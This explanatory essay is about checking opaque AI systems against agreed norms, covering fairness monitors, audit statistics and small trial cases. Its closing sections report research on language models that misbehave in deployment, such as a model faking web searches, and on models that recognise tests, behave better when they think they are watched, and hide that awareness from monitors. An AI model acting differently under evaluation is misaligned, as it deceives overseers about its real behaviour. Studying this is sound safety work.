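| $3,050 | 29.5% | Approval |
| $2,950 | 30.5% | Nothing |
| $2,850 | 31.6% | Nothing |

Suppose the bank approves the first applicant and refuses the other two. All three decisions satisfy the 30 per cent norm. But the first two applicants' incomes differ by no more than the $100 limit for similar customers, so the bank has broken the relational norm by treating them differently. If it approves the second applicant to correct this, it starts the chain of approvals described earlier.

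When a monitor checks the bank's policy, the result can depend on who happens to apply. If nobody earning $2,950 applies, the log contains only an approval at $3,050 and a refusal at $2,850. Those incomes are $200 apart, so the relational norm does not compare them and the monitor finds no violation, even though the policy is unchanged.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), use a graded condition that avoids the chain. In their model, a system gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a fixed answer. The probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people:

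D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to applicant x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision.

Suppose a $100 difference in income counts as a distance of 0.1, with everything else equal. The 30 per cent norm requires the bank to approve anyone who earns more than $3,000. Under the graded condition, an applicant on $2,950 must have at least a 95 per cent chance of approval, and one on $2,850 at least 85 per cent. The bank may refuse everyone who earns $2,000 or less, for whom the payments would take at least 45 per cent of income. Applicants with similar incomes still get nearly the same treatment, but small differences in treatment can now add up to a large one across the income range.

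The drawback is that the bank has to decide borderline cases by lottery. If it insists on a firm yes or no, every probability is either 0 or 1, and the condition again requires the same answer for any two people less than a distance of 1 apart, and so for everyone linked by a chain of such pairs. The idea suits interest rates better, because rates can change gradually. The bank could promise that a $100 difference in income never changes the rate by more than 0.1 percentage points, which would rule out the gap between the two neighbours without a lottery.

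The graded condition is also harder to check for approvals. The log records whether the bank approved an applicant but not how likely approval was, so the checker needs the system's underlying scores or many repeated trials. Someone must also decide, at the interpretation stage, how much a $100 difference matters.

### Searching the log for unequal treatment

In 2019, Aler Tubella and colleagues thought that comparing each decision with all the bank's earlier ones would be very inefficient. Gupta and colleagues have since built Clemont, a tool that makes such comparisons while a system is in use. The user sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar and how far apart their outputs may be. After each new decision, the tool searches the log for similar past inputs that led to a different result and returns all the conflicting cases for a person to examine.

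The simplest version compares the new case with every stored case. A faster version first sorts past cases into bands. If incomes within $100 count as similar, the tool can use bands $100 wide and compare an applicant with an income of $2,950 only with people in her own band and the two next to it. People in neighbouring bands can be almost $200 apart, so the tool then checks the exact figures for that smaller group. The faster version works when two cases count as similar only if each feature is close enough separately, as in the mortgage norm, which sets separate limits for age bracket, income and loan size.

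Gupta and colleagues report that the tool detects violations in a few seconds or less per decision, even for models with more than 350 million parameters and inputs with about 150,000 features. A mortgage application has far fewer features, and the applicant can wait a few seconds. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason for a bank to avoid this norm.

In experiments on image classifiers and standard fairness datasets, the monitors found violations in all but a few of the fairness cases. Models trained to be robust or fair generally had fewer violations, but many still had some. This supports checking whether a model follows a norm even when it was trained to do so.

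Storage is a bigger problem than speed. A monitor that compares individuals has to keep every past decision and the applicant's details, whereas one that tracks group averages can discard individual cases and keep a few statistics. A bank that deletes old applications to protect privacy cannot compare new applicants with those whose applications it deleted.

Gupta and colleagues also recognise the problem of cut-offs, so they apply the requirement only to inputs that occur. A system can then pass if nobody near the cut-off applies. That may happen at a small bank, but a large one will probably receive applications close to it on both sides. Once a log contains one conflicting pair, no later decision can remove it, so a count of violations would be more useful to the bank's managers than a pass-or-fail verdict.

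### Estimating unfairness from a stream of decisions

Other relational norms concern groups. Suppose a bank promises to approve the same share of applicants from groups A and B. The checker has to estimate both shares and how much chance could have affected them, because no single pair of decisions can break the promise. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that does this for systems whose workings are unknown.

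The monitor treats lending as a stream of events. An applicant arrives from one of the groups, the bank approves or refuses her, and if she gets the loan, she repays it or defaults. The user writes the quantity to monitor as a formula, such as the probability of approval in group A minus the probability in group B. After each event, the monitor updates its estimate and gives an interval that should contain the true value at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent.

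To check for equal approvals, the monitor in effect pairs applicants from A with applicants from B. Each pair scores 1 if only the applicant from A got a loan, −1 if only the applicant from B did, and 0 if both or neither did. The average score estimates the gap between the groups' approval rates. The monitor does not need the order of applications, so it can store counts instead of individual cases.

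The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true value. For scores between −1 and 1, *n* pairs and 95 per cent confidence, it gives:

margin = √(2 ln(2/0.05) / *n*) ≈ 2.72/√*n*

The realistic lender from the earlier comparison of fairness norms approves 62 per cent of group A and 48 per cent of group B, a true gap of 14 percentage points. After 100 applicants from each group, the margin is 27 points, so an estimate of 14 would be compatible with anything from −13 to 41, and the monitor could not tell which group the bank favours. After 1,000 applicants from each group, the interval would run from about 5 to 23 points. A margin of 5 points requires about 2,950 applicants from each group. If only one applicant in twenty belongs to group B, the bank has to process about 59,000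 applications first. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are conservative and that a closer analysis of particular norms could tighten them.

The guarantee also assumes that the events form a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, which means that the probability of each event depends only on the event just before it and that these probabilities never change. Henzinger and colleagues note that this excludes retraining. If the bank retrains its model every month, the monitor averages the behaviour of several different models. A recession that changes who applies would cause the same problem. The bank could restart the monitor after each change, but one month's decisions might be too few for a useful estimate.

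Norms about errors need a further assumption, because the log has no repayment record for refused applicants. Henzinger and colleagues work around this for equal opportunity, the half of equal odds that concerns people who can repay. They use Bayes' rule to rewrite the share of these people whom the bank approves:

(share of the group approved × share of those approved who repay) ÷ share of the group able to repay

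The monitor can estimate the first two quantities from the log, but the user has to supply the third. In the earlier example, the bank approves 48 of 100 applicants in group B, and 36 of them repay. If 40 of the 100 are able to repay, the bank has approved 90 per cent of those people, the same as in group A. If the user wrongly assumes that 45 are able to repay, the figure drops to 80 per cent and the monitor reports a 10-point gap that doesn't exist. Logging more decisions will narrow the interval around the wrong figure but won't correct the error.

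On a 2017 laptop, the monitor took less than a millisecond on average to update its estimate and stored only a few dozen numbers. Henzinger and colleagues ran it on simulated lending and college admissions, where they knew the true values, and its estimates centred on those values. Because they generated the data from fixed Markov chains, the experiments did not test how well the monitor works for a real bank that changes its model.

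They also built a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior belief about the system and revises it as decisions arrive. It can reach a precise answer sooner if the prior is good, but in the experiments its output varied drastically with the choice of prior. That makes it awkward for an audit in which the bank and its critics start from different beliefs.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk of false alarms when a monitor checks a system after every decision. A 95 per cent interval can be correct in the *pointwise* sense, meaning that it has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at any one moment fixed in advance. But each further check is another chance to be wrong. If a bank checked twenty independent batches of decisions, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least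 one false alarm. Repeated checks of the same growing log share data, so the risk rises more slowly.

The 2025 paper therefore adds *uniform* intervals, which have at least a 95 per cent chance of being correct at all moments simultaneously, including future ones. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to being correct at any single moment that someone chooses by looking at the data. Because an alarm goes off at such a moment, a bank that acts on alarms should use uniform intervals. They are wider than pointwise ones, so the bank will wait longer to confirm a real gap.

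The 2025 paper also changes what the monitor measures, as Henzinger and colleagues now define fairness by the long-run averages of the run that actually takes place. Suppose a bank tosses a coin on its first day to choose between a model that favours group A and one that favours group B. Averaged over both outcomes, the bank is fair, but its customers only ever deal with one model, so under the new definition the bank is biased whichever way the coin falls. The paper also covers monitors that observe only part of each event, such as an applicant's group but not her credit score. These monitors need stronger assumptions, including that the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern.

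*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such monitors easier to use by extending RTLola, a language for describing checks on streams of data. A user can write "raise an alarm if the approval rates of two groups differ by more than this amount" in a single line close to the mathematical definition. A check on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shrank from 30 lines to 13. Shorter checks help with the glass-box method because the people who agreed on a norm are more likely to recognise it in the code.

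Baumeister and colleagues also tried FairMon on real decisions. European law requires large online platforms to report their content-moderation decisions to a public database, which FairMon can read without access to the platforms' own systems. For the Google Play Store in December 2025, the researchers found that automated systems consistently handled more than 90 per cent of moderation decisions on Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80 per cent on weekdays but came close to 100 per cent at weekends.

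FairMon calculates the shares it observes, which users can smooth towards a prior guess, but it does not give error bounds like those of Henzinger and colleagues. Some of the daily swings for German could therefore be chance if few cases arrived on those days. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the weekend pattern, which would make sense if German-speaking moderators mostly work from Monday to Friday. A regulator would have to ask Google whether that is the reason, because the database records the platform's decisions but not how it staffs moderation.

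## What has been built on the idea, and what did it show?

*Governance by Glass-Box* ends with a list of future work that includes a formal language for requirements, a link to formal verification, working glass boxes, a single formalism for the whole hierarchy from requirements up to values, and a study of which systems satisfy a given glass box.

The norms in a glass box can rule out more systems than their drafters intended. For example, a bank that adopts both equal approvals and equal odds can exclude every system that does better than a lottery.

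The follow-up work has mostly consisted of small examples. Three of them concern a military drone, a system for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, and a film recommender.

### A surveillance drone and its operator

In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) applied the method to an unarmed military drone that flies autonomously over an area and gathers intelligence with a camera. They assume that the operator has no contact with the drone during the flight, for example because of electronic warfare. They treat the drone as opaque because manufacturers often keep the software secret, and the people accountable for a flight may lack the training to check it anyway.

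In earlier work, Verdiesen and others had mapped how people control autonomous weapons before, during and after use. They found two gaps during use. The operator has no continuing control over a system that chooses its own means to a goal, and no institution supervises the system while it runs. Verdiesen and colleagues proposed the glass-box method to fill these gaps.

They changed the method so that norms could apply to the operator as well as the drone. A norm can require someone to check the weather, get approval for the mission or review the images afterwards. Checking only the flight path would not reveal that someone had launched the drone without approval. The same change would close the gap in the bank's privacy norm, because a norm that binds the loan officer could forbid intrusive questions as well as data entry. But to check whether the officer followed that norm, someone would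 have to sit in on interviews or ask applicants about them.

Three of the drone's norms concern its route. It must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones, and avoid places where an enemy could interfere with its electronics. These norms are easy to check with a map and a record of the flight. Verdiesen and colleagues leave vaguer norms to future work, such as those on privacy when a drone gathers information near a village.

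They modelled the procedures before and after the flight as *coloured Petri nets*. A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which tokens mark what has happened so far. A step can happen only when every position leading into it holds a token. In the coloured version, tokens also carry data, such as which mission they belong to. A checker can add a token when an observation is positive and withhold it when negative, so a failed check stops the process from continuing.

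In the model of flight planning, the planners first check whether they have a map and whether the weather is good enough for the camera. They then check that they know the boundaries of the area of operations, the restricted zones and the electronic threats. If a boundary is missing, they go back and request it. Once all the checks succeed, they calculate a flight path, seek approval and request a drone.

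After the flight, evaluators compare the actual route with the planned one and with the three norms. They note any violation in a debriefing report, which a review can use to hold people to account and improve the norms for the next mission. Because the evaluators work by hand and slow checks can delay operations, Verdiesen and colleagues suggest making some checks only at random intervals. If evaluators examined one flight in five, they would have a 20 per cent chance of catching any particular violation, and about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one if the drone strayed on ten flights.

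Verdiesen and colleagues call the model a "toy example", and Verdiesen repeats the label in her thesis. The model shows that someone can write such norms into a planning procedure and follow them through to a report. But it simulates the procedure, not the drone, so it gives no evidence of how often a real drone would break the norms or whether a real debriefing team would notice.

Her thesis describes two ways to evaluate the model. Software could compute every state that the process can reach to check, for instance, whether a mission can ever go ahead without approval. Or experts in drone missions could judge whether the model matches what they do. She ran out of time to validate the simulation.

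The example also doesn't close the gaps that prompted it. The glass box was meant to provide oversight during deployment, but the model covers only the periods before take-off and after landing, so nobody can intervene when the drone enters a restricted zone. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which follows from their assumption that communication is impossible. The check after landing also needs a reliable record of the route. If the record comes from the drone's own satellite navigation, an enemy could use false signals to send the drone into a restricted zone while the record shows it outside.

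### A monitor for uncertain norms

Whether a drone crossed a boundary has a yes-or-no answer, but other norms depend on the circumstances of each case. A diagnostic system trained on patients from many hospitals could be accurate in general and still recommend something that one hospital's protocol advises against for a particular patient. In *Monitoring AI systems*, Onnes (2022) proposed a separate program that compares a system's outputs with what people expect of it in the place where they use it. People set the expectations, and the monitor only reports outputs that depart from them.

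This differs from ordinary *anomaly detection*, which usually learns from data what normally happens and reports exceptions, such as possible credit-card fraud. If most doctors at a hospital ignored a protocol, a detector trained on their decisions might report the few who followed it. Onnes therefore wanted to build the monitor's model from what people think should happen.

*Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) offers such a monitor as a "first step" towards a technical glass box. The monitor represents acceptable behaviour with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows connect variables that depend directly on one another, with probabilities attached to each variable. The network includes the AI system's inputs and output, as well as facts about the context that the AI system does not use, such as a patient's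 age or the hospital's protocol. Experts can build and inspect the network even if nobody can inspect the AI system.

For each decision, the monitor calculates how badly the output fits the input:

IOconfl = log [Pr(output) × Pr(input) / Pr(output and input)]

The probabilities all come from the experts' network and are conditional on the context of the case. The fraction is the probability of the output without the input, divided by its probability given the input. IOconfl is therefore positive if the input makes the output less probable and negative if it makes the output more probable.

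The formula adapts an older measure that engineers have used to detect abnormal sensor readings in production plants. The older measure also reacts to conflicts among the inputs. If a patient had two symptoms that rarely occur together, a monitor using it would raise an alarm even though the AI system did nothing wrong. Onnes and colleagues subtract the conflict among the inputs, which leaves only the conflict between the input and the output.

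The obvious rule, flagging any output with a positive score, can go badly wrong. Suppose a hospital's network covers four treatments, and a patient's test results change its probability for treatment A from 0.9 to 0.8 and for treatment B from 0.01 to 0.05. The other two treatments share the remaining probability.

| AI system's recommendation | Probability before results | Probability after results | IOconfl | Flagged above 0? |
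|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Treatment B | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.61 | No |

The monitor would flag A, which still has a high probability of being right according to the network, and accept B, which has a very low one. This is because the rule depends only on whether the probability rose or fell, not on its final value. Onnes and colleagues recognised that a fall in probability might not be enough to justify an alarm.

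They replaced the fixed threshold in a follow-up paper, *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*. They assume that the AI system returns the output it considers most probable. If there are *r* possible outputs, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/*r*. With four treatments, for example, they can't all be below 25 per cent. If the experts' network agreed with the AI system, it would also give the chosen output at least 1/*r*, and the fraction inside IOconfl could not exceed *r* × Pr(output). The monitor therefore flags an output when:

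IOconfl > log [*r* × Pr(output)]

Pr(output) appears on both sides and cancels out, so the monitor flags an output if the network, given the input and the context, assigns it a probability below 1/*r*. In the example, the cut-off is 0.25, so the monitor accepts A and flags B.

This is a clear improvement and also makes the measure of conflict unnecessary, because the monitor only has to look up one probability. But the cut-off depends on how finely the designers divide the outputs. If the hospital listed 25 treatments instead of four, the cut-off would fall to 0.04, and the monitor would accept B at 0.05. The hospital could make its monitor more lenient just by splitting each treatment into several dosages.

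It is also unclear what a probability means in a model of norms. Suppose a protocol allows either of two treatments, and doctors choose the first for 70 per cent of patients. If the network contains those figures, the monitor will flag every recommendation of the second treatment because 0.3 is below 0.5, even though the protocol allows it. Onnes and colleagues say they use "norms" to mean what people should do, not what they usually do, so the experts who build the network can't simply enter how often doctors choose each treatment. The papers don't explain how the experts should turn a protocol into probabilities.

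To compare the thresholds, Onnes and colleagues used CHILD, an existing network built with medical experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It supports a preliminary diagnosis of heart disease in newborns from information reported over the phone. They simulated an AI system by reducing the same network to four reported signs and the diagnosis. The simulated system therefore agreed with the full network, except that it had no information about the baby's age or whether the baby had been short of oxygen at birth.

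Onnes and colleagues tested the diagnosis for each of the 40 possible combinations of the four signs in six contexts, which gave 240 cases. The older measure flagged 28 cases, IOconfl flagged 12 with a threshold of 0 and 5 with the new threshold. The three methods had only one flagged case in common.

In one example, the simulated system diagnosed tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect. The older measure flagged this diagnosis in all six contexts, and IOconfl with a threshold of 0 flagged it in none. With the new threshold, the monitor flagged it only for the youngest babies who had been short of oxygen at birth. The monitor should raise this kind of alarm, because the alarm depends on facts the AI system did not consider.

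The experiment shows that the choice of threshold changes which cases the monitor flags, but it does not show which threshold is best. Onnes and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with the alarms, and they say a children's heart specialist would have to assess the alarms. The experiment also did not involve norms as they define them. CHILD represents how diseases and symptoms occur together, so an alarm means that a diagnosis is improbable, not that it violates a protocol. They say that creating a properly researched normative model was far beyond the scope of their work. The monitor came from a project at Utrecht that ran from September 2020 to September 2025, and Utrecht University's *A.T. (Annet) Onnes MSc* lists the project as completed.

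### Questioning a film recommender

Unlike a monitor, which has to wait for cases to arrive, a tester can choose them. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) organises a test as a dialogue between two programs. The *investigator* starts from a policy and selects groups of inputs for the test. The *suspect*, a wrapper around the opaque system, runs the system on those inputs and describes each output in the policy's terms. An *acceptance protocol* then determines whether the answers comply with the policy.

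In the dialogue, the suspect produces a list of statements such as "the recommendations for this film were highly varied". A person can read the list and see which questions led to the verdict, which is harder with a single score. The dialogue is not in ordinary language, and the opaque system does not explain or defend its decisions.

Aler Tubella and colleagues tried glass-box verification on a recommender that takes a user and a film and suggests ten other films. They trained it on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. Independent action films directed by women are scarce in the data, so the recommender might make poor recommendations to people who like them. The policy therefore contains one norm, which requires the recommendations to cover at least ten genres when the input is such a film.

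The example translates even this simple norm incorrectly. The norm accepts recommendations that cover exactly ten genres, but the suspect in the example labels variety "high" only above ten and "medium" from six to ten. A recommender that always covered exactly ten genres would obey the norm but never receive the label the norm requires. The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows why someone should compare the checking program with the wording that stakeholders agreed on.

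The investigator asks about seven groups of films: those directed by women, independent films, action films, and each combination of these. For each group, the suspect labels the variety of the recommendations as high, medium or low. Two answers conflict if they concern the same user and similar films but have different labels. Aler Tubella and colleagues use this rule to define consistency, on the principle that similar inputs should lead to outputs with the same properties.

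They handle the conflicts with *formal argumentation*, a branch of logic for working out which claims someone can accept together when some contradict others. One approach, grounded semantics, accepts only claims that survive every challenge. Another, stable semantics, finds each set of claims that has no internal conflict but conflicts with every claim outside it. These sets can represent different interpretations of the same evidence.

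In the published example, the suspect gives ten answers about films directed by women. Three conflict with nothing, so both approaches accept them. Each of the other seven conflicts with at least one other answer, and there are four stable sets. The list of conflicts can't be right as printed, because it includes four answers that all conflict with one another. That would require four different labels, and the suspect has only three.

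The acceptance rule has a more serious problem. Its strict version requires every label in the investigator's question to appear in every acceptable set of answers. The question in the example includes high, medium and low variety. A recommender that gave highly varied suggestions for every film would obey the norm perfectly but still fail, because the labels "medium" and "low" would never appear.

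The investigator could ask only about high variety, but this creates the opposite problem. The suspect reports only answers that match the question, so it would leave out every film with medium or low variety. One independent action film directed by a woman, with varied recommendations, would be enough to pass all seven questions, even if the recommender broke the norm for every other film of that kind.

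Taken literally, the rule tests whether a set of labels describes the system consistently, not whether the system obeys the policy. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that other rules are possible. A checker could require the label "high" for every film the norm covers. That would test the norm correctly, but it would need only a list of films and their labels, with no theory of argumentation. The theory might be more useful for the bank's promise to treat similar applicants alike, where a conflict between answers is itself a violation.

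Aler Tubella and colleagues also print the dialogue for just one of the seven groups and do not report whether the recommender complied with the norm. They note that the approach won't work if a tester can't construct inputs that match the policy or describe the outputs in the policy's terms. That limits the approach to people with permission to run trial cases. An applicant who wants to challenge a particular decision needs a different method. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) had already considered that situation in *Contestable Black Boxes* and proposed contracts for checking compliance.

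### Envelopment at the Danish Business Authority

None of these examples involves an organisation using the method in its daily work. The closest evidence of such use concerns *envelopment*, a similar idea with a different origin. In robotics, an envelope is an environment arranged so that a machine can do its job without causing harm. A dishwasher can't recognise a plate or adapt to a messy kitchen, but it works well inside a closed box with racks that hold the plates in position.

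The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2020 that people should constrain AI systems in the same way instead of demanding that every algorithm be transparent. This requires knowing a system's training data, inputs, purpose, possible outputs and boundaries, but not how it reaches each decision.

Robbins and the 2019 paper both argue that people can control a system without understanding its internal workings, but they propose different kinds of control. A glass box turns a value into rules for judging the system's decisions. An envelope limits where the system operates and what it can affect, based on the harms it could cause. A bank could envelop its lending system by using it only for small loans and sending all other applications to a loan officer. This would reduce the damage from a bad decision but would not establish whether the decisions on small loans were fair.

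Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, studied envelopment at the Danish Business Authority. They report that putting envelopes around its AI systems let the agency use models that performed well but were hard to explain, while keeping the risks under control. They call the approach "sociotechnical" because its success depended on how people and technology worked together. The drone example similarly takes people into account by applying norms to the operator.

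The case is valuable because it comes from a working organisation. It supports the general claim that an agency can manage opaque systems without making them transparent, but it is weaker evidence for the glass-box method. The agency did not derive its controls from values through a hierarchy of norms, and an organisation that envelops its own system can choose the training data, which an outside checker usually can't. Asatiani and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory case study. A single case can show that an approach is workable, but showing that envelopment prevents more mistakes than other precautions would require a comparison with similar agencies.

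### How much of the 2019 agenda is complete

Researchers have made some progress on every task in the 2019 paper, but much of it comes from people who were not trying to build a glass box.

| Task | What exists | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A formal language for requirements | Short, readable checks in FairMon, and rule languages for autonomous agents | A way to express norms that need judgement |
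| A link to formal verification | Proofs for small networks and for agents with a known design | Proofs for large opaque systems |
| A formalism from requirements to values | The counts-as logic of Aler Tubella and Dignum | A test of it on a working system |
| A study of which systems comply | Results about particular norms, such as the conflict between fairness definitions | A general account |
| Implementations | The drone, diagnosis and film examples | A glass box in regular use |

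The formalism linking requirements to values came first, in 2019. Verdiesen and colleagues mention it as one way to calculate which values a drone has respected, but they built their example with Petri nets, which represent the order of steps, not the link from a norm to a value. The diagnosis and film examples don't use the counts-as hierarchy either. The hierarchy so far remains a design on paper, and nobody knows whether it would stay manageable with hundreds of norms and several contexts.

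Languages for requirements have advanced further. FairMon and the other fairness monitors can express many relational norms and check them on a stream of real decisions. But they start from a finished formula that doesn't record which value it serves or who chose it. A bank could link each formula to its value by attaching a counts-as record. None of the projects tried this, which is a little surprising because it would take more administrative work than new mathematics.

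Research on *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) covers more of the process. These rules specify how an autonomous agent, such as a care robot, should respond to events. Researchers have developed methods for eliciting the rules, finding problems in them and verifying that an agent complies. This work provides much of what the 2019 paper called for in a formal language and a link to verification, but proving compliance still requires a description of how the agent works.

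Each of the three examples leaves out a different part of the method. Verdiesen elicited values from a panel but took the drone's norms from existing military rules. Onnes and colleagues built a monitor but tested it with a medical network that contains no norms. Aler Tubella and colleagues wrote the film norm themselves and did not report whether the recommender obeyed it. The bank in the 2019 example would have to start with stakeholders' stated values and end by checking a system in everyday use, and none of the three did both.

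## What does a passed check prove, and what can it miss?

Suppose the bank has written down all its norms, its lending system passes every check, and it wants to tell customers that its lending is fair. Going by the abstract of *Governance by Glass-Box*, the bank could call this a "guarantee", but the paper's more cautious passages support only an approximation of fairness that holds in "a specific context".

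To get from a clean log to "our lending is fair", the bank has to make three inferences:

- The decisions nobody checked also meet the requirements.
- Meeting the requirements amounts to meeting the norms.
- Meeting the norms amounts to being fair.

Statistics can help with unchecked decisions, but they can't correct a requirement that fails to fully capture the value behind it, however many decisions an auditor reads.

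### From checked decisions to unchecked ones

If a monitor compares every decision with the 30 per cent norm and finds no violation, the system has met that requirement so far. The bank needs a complete log and a correct monitor to establish this, but no statistics. It still has to infer whether the system will meet the requirement for future applicants.

An auditor who tests a sample has to make an inference about past decisions too. Suppose she draws 3,000 at random from a very large number and finds no violations. If the system breaks the requirement in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She can work out how large *p* would have to be for that chance to fall to 5 per cent:

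(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval when a sample contains no violations.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations in a million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

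The auditor's 3,000 clean cases are therefore compatible with 1,000 violations in a million decisions. The true number could also be zero, because the rule gives only an upper limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns against treating that limit as an estimate. Regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

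The ceiling can be low for applicants as a whole but high for a small group. If one applicant in a hundred is self-employed, the sample contains only about 30 self-employed people, so the ceiling for them is about 10 per cent.

A passed check is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly every case. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no one reports a burglary, which is more reassuring if 99 per cent of residents answered than if 10 per cent did. Suppose a small bank made only 3,100 decisions last year and the auditor checked 3,000 of them at random. A single violation would have had only a 3 per cent chance of being among the 100 she didn't check, so she can be fairly confident that there were none.

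Sampling works badly for relational norms. If the auditor draws 3,000 decisions from a million, each decision has a 0.3 per cent chance of being in her sample. The chance that she draws both decisions in a given conflicting pair is about 1 in 111,000. To test whether the bank treats similar applicants alike, she would do better to search the whole log or submit matched pairs of trial applications.

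*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to the bank. If the auditor's program detects only half the violations, her ceiling on the violation rate doubles to 0.2 per cent. If she made her 3,000 cases by altering 30 real applications a hundred times each, and the variants of each application tend to pass or fail together, she has little more than 30 independent cases.

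### When the system or its applicants change

The rule of three also requires future cases to resemble the tested ones. If the bank retrains its model, the 3,000 clean cases are evidence about a system it no longer uses. A bank that retrains every month would need a new sample each month to keep the same ceiling.

The violation rate can rise without any change to the model if the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5 per cent of self-employed applicants and nobody else. While they make up 1 per cent of applicants, the overall violation rate is 0.05 per cent, and a sample of 3,000 has about a one in five chance of containing no violations. If layoffs push many people into self-employment and their share rises to 10 per cent, the bank will commit 5,000 violations in a million decisions, five times the auditor's ceiling. Statisticians call such a change in the cases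 a *distribution shift*.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well tests of OpenAI's models predict their behaviour after release. They took the opening part of real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then labelled 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

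When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time. It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than simply assuming the previous model's rates in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, because without the technical differences the largest error would have been a factor of about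 2.5. That result comes from successive versions of similar models, and the researchers caution against extending it to a model with substantially new abilities.

Even a huge sample can miss a rare catastrophic failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of one that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

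### When the system recognises a test

A sample is also misleading if the system behaves differently because someone is testing it. This is unlikely for a simple credit-scoring formula, which responds only to the figures in an application. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from an evaluation. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation transcript received a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89,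 and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers was the best in its family.

These figures probably exceed what models recognise unprompted, because the researchers asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model. They could also be too low if a model hid what it recognised, which Li and colleagues did not test. The choice of transcripts also affects the result. In a separate experiment, which model had written the real-use transcripts explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores; ideally, it would explain none.

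Recognition was even better on OpenAI's own tests. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of the difference. When the researchers instead built tests by continuing real conversations, the rate stayed close to that for real use.

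Developers also look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model shows significant rates of test awareness and does not always put it into words. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* notes that monitoring outputs will systematically miss awareness that a model acts on but doesn't state.

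*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to find out what makes a model suspect it is being tested. They took tasks from the institute's own everyday use of an AI coding tool and reran them in a test environment. If a model suspects a test only in the test environment, the environment is unrealistic. If the task itself makes the model suspicious, it would presumably be just as suspicious when a real user set the same task, so the test can still represent real use. This is reassuring only if the test contains the same mix of tasks as real use, and many safety tests deliberately use a different mix.

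Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if it had been behaving better because it believed it was being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a test and changing behaviour in openly available models, although it examined the effect on behaviour in depth in just one of them.

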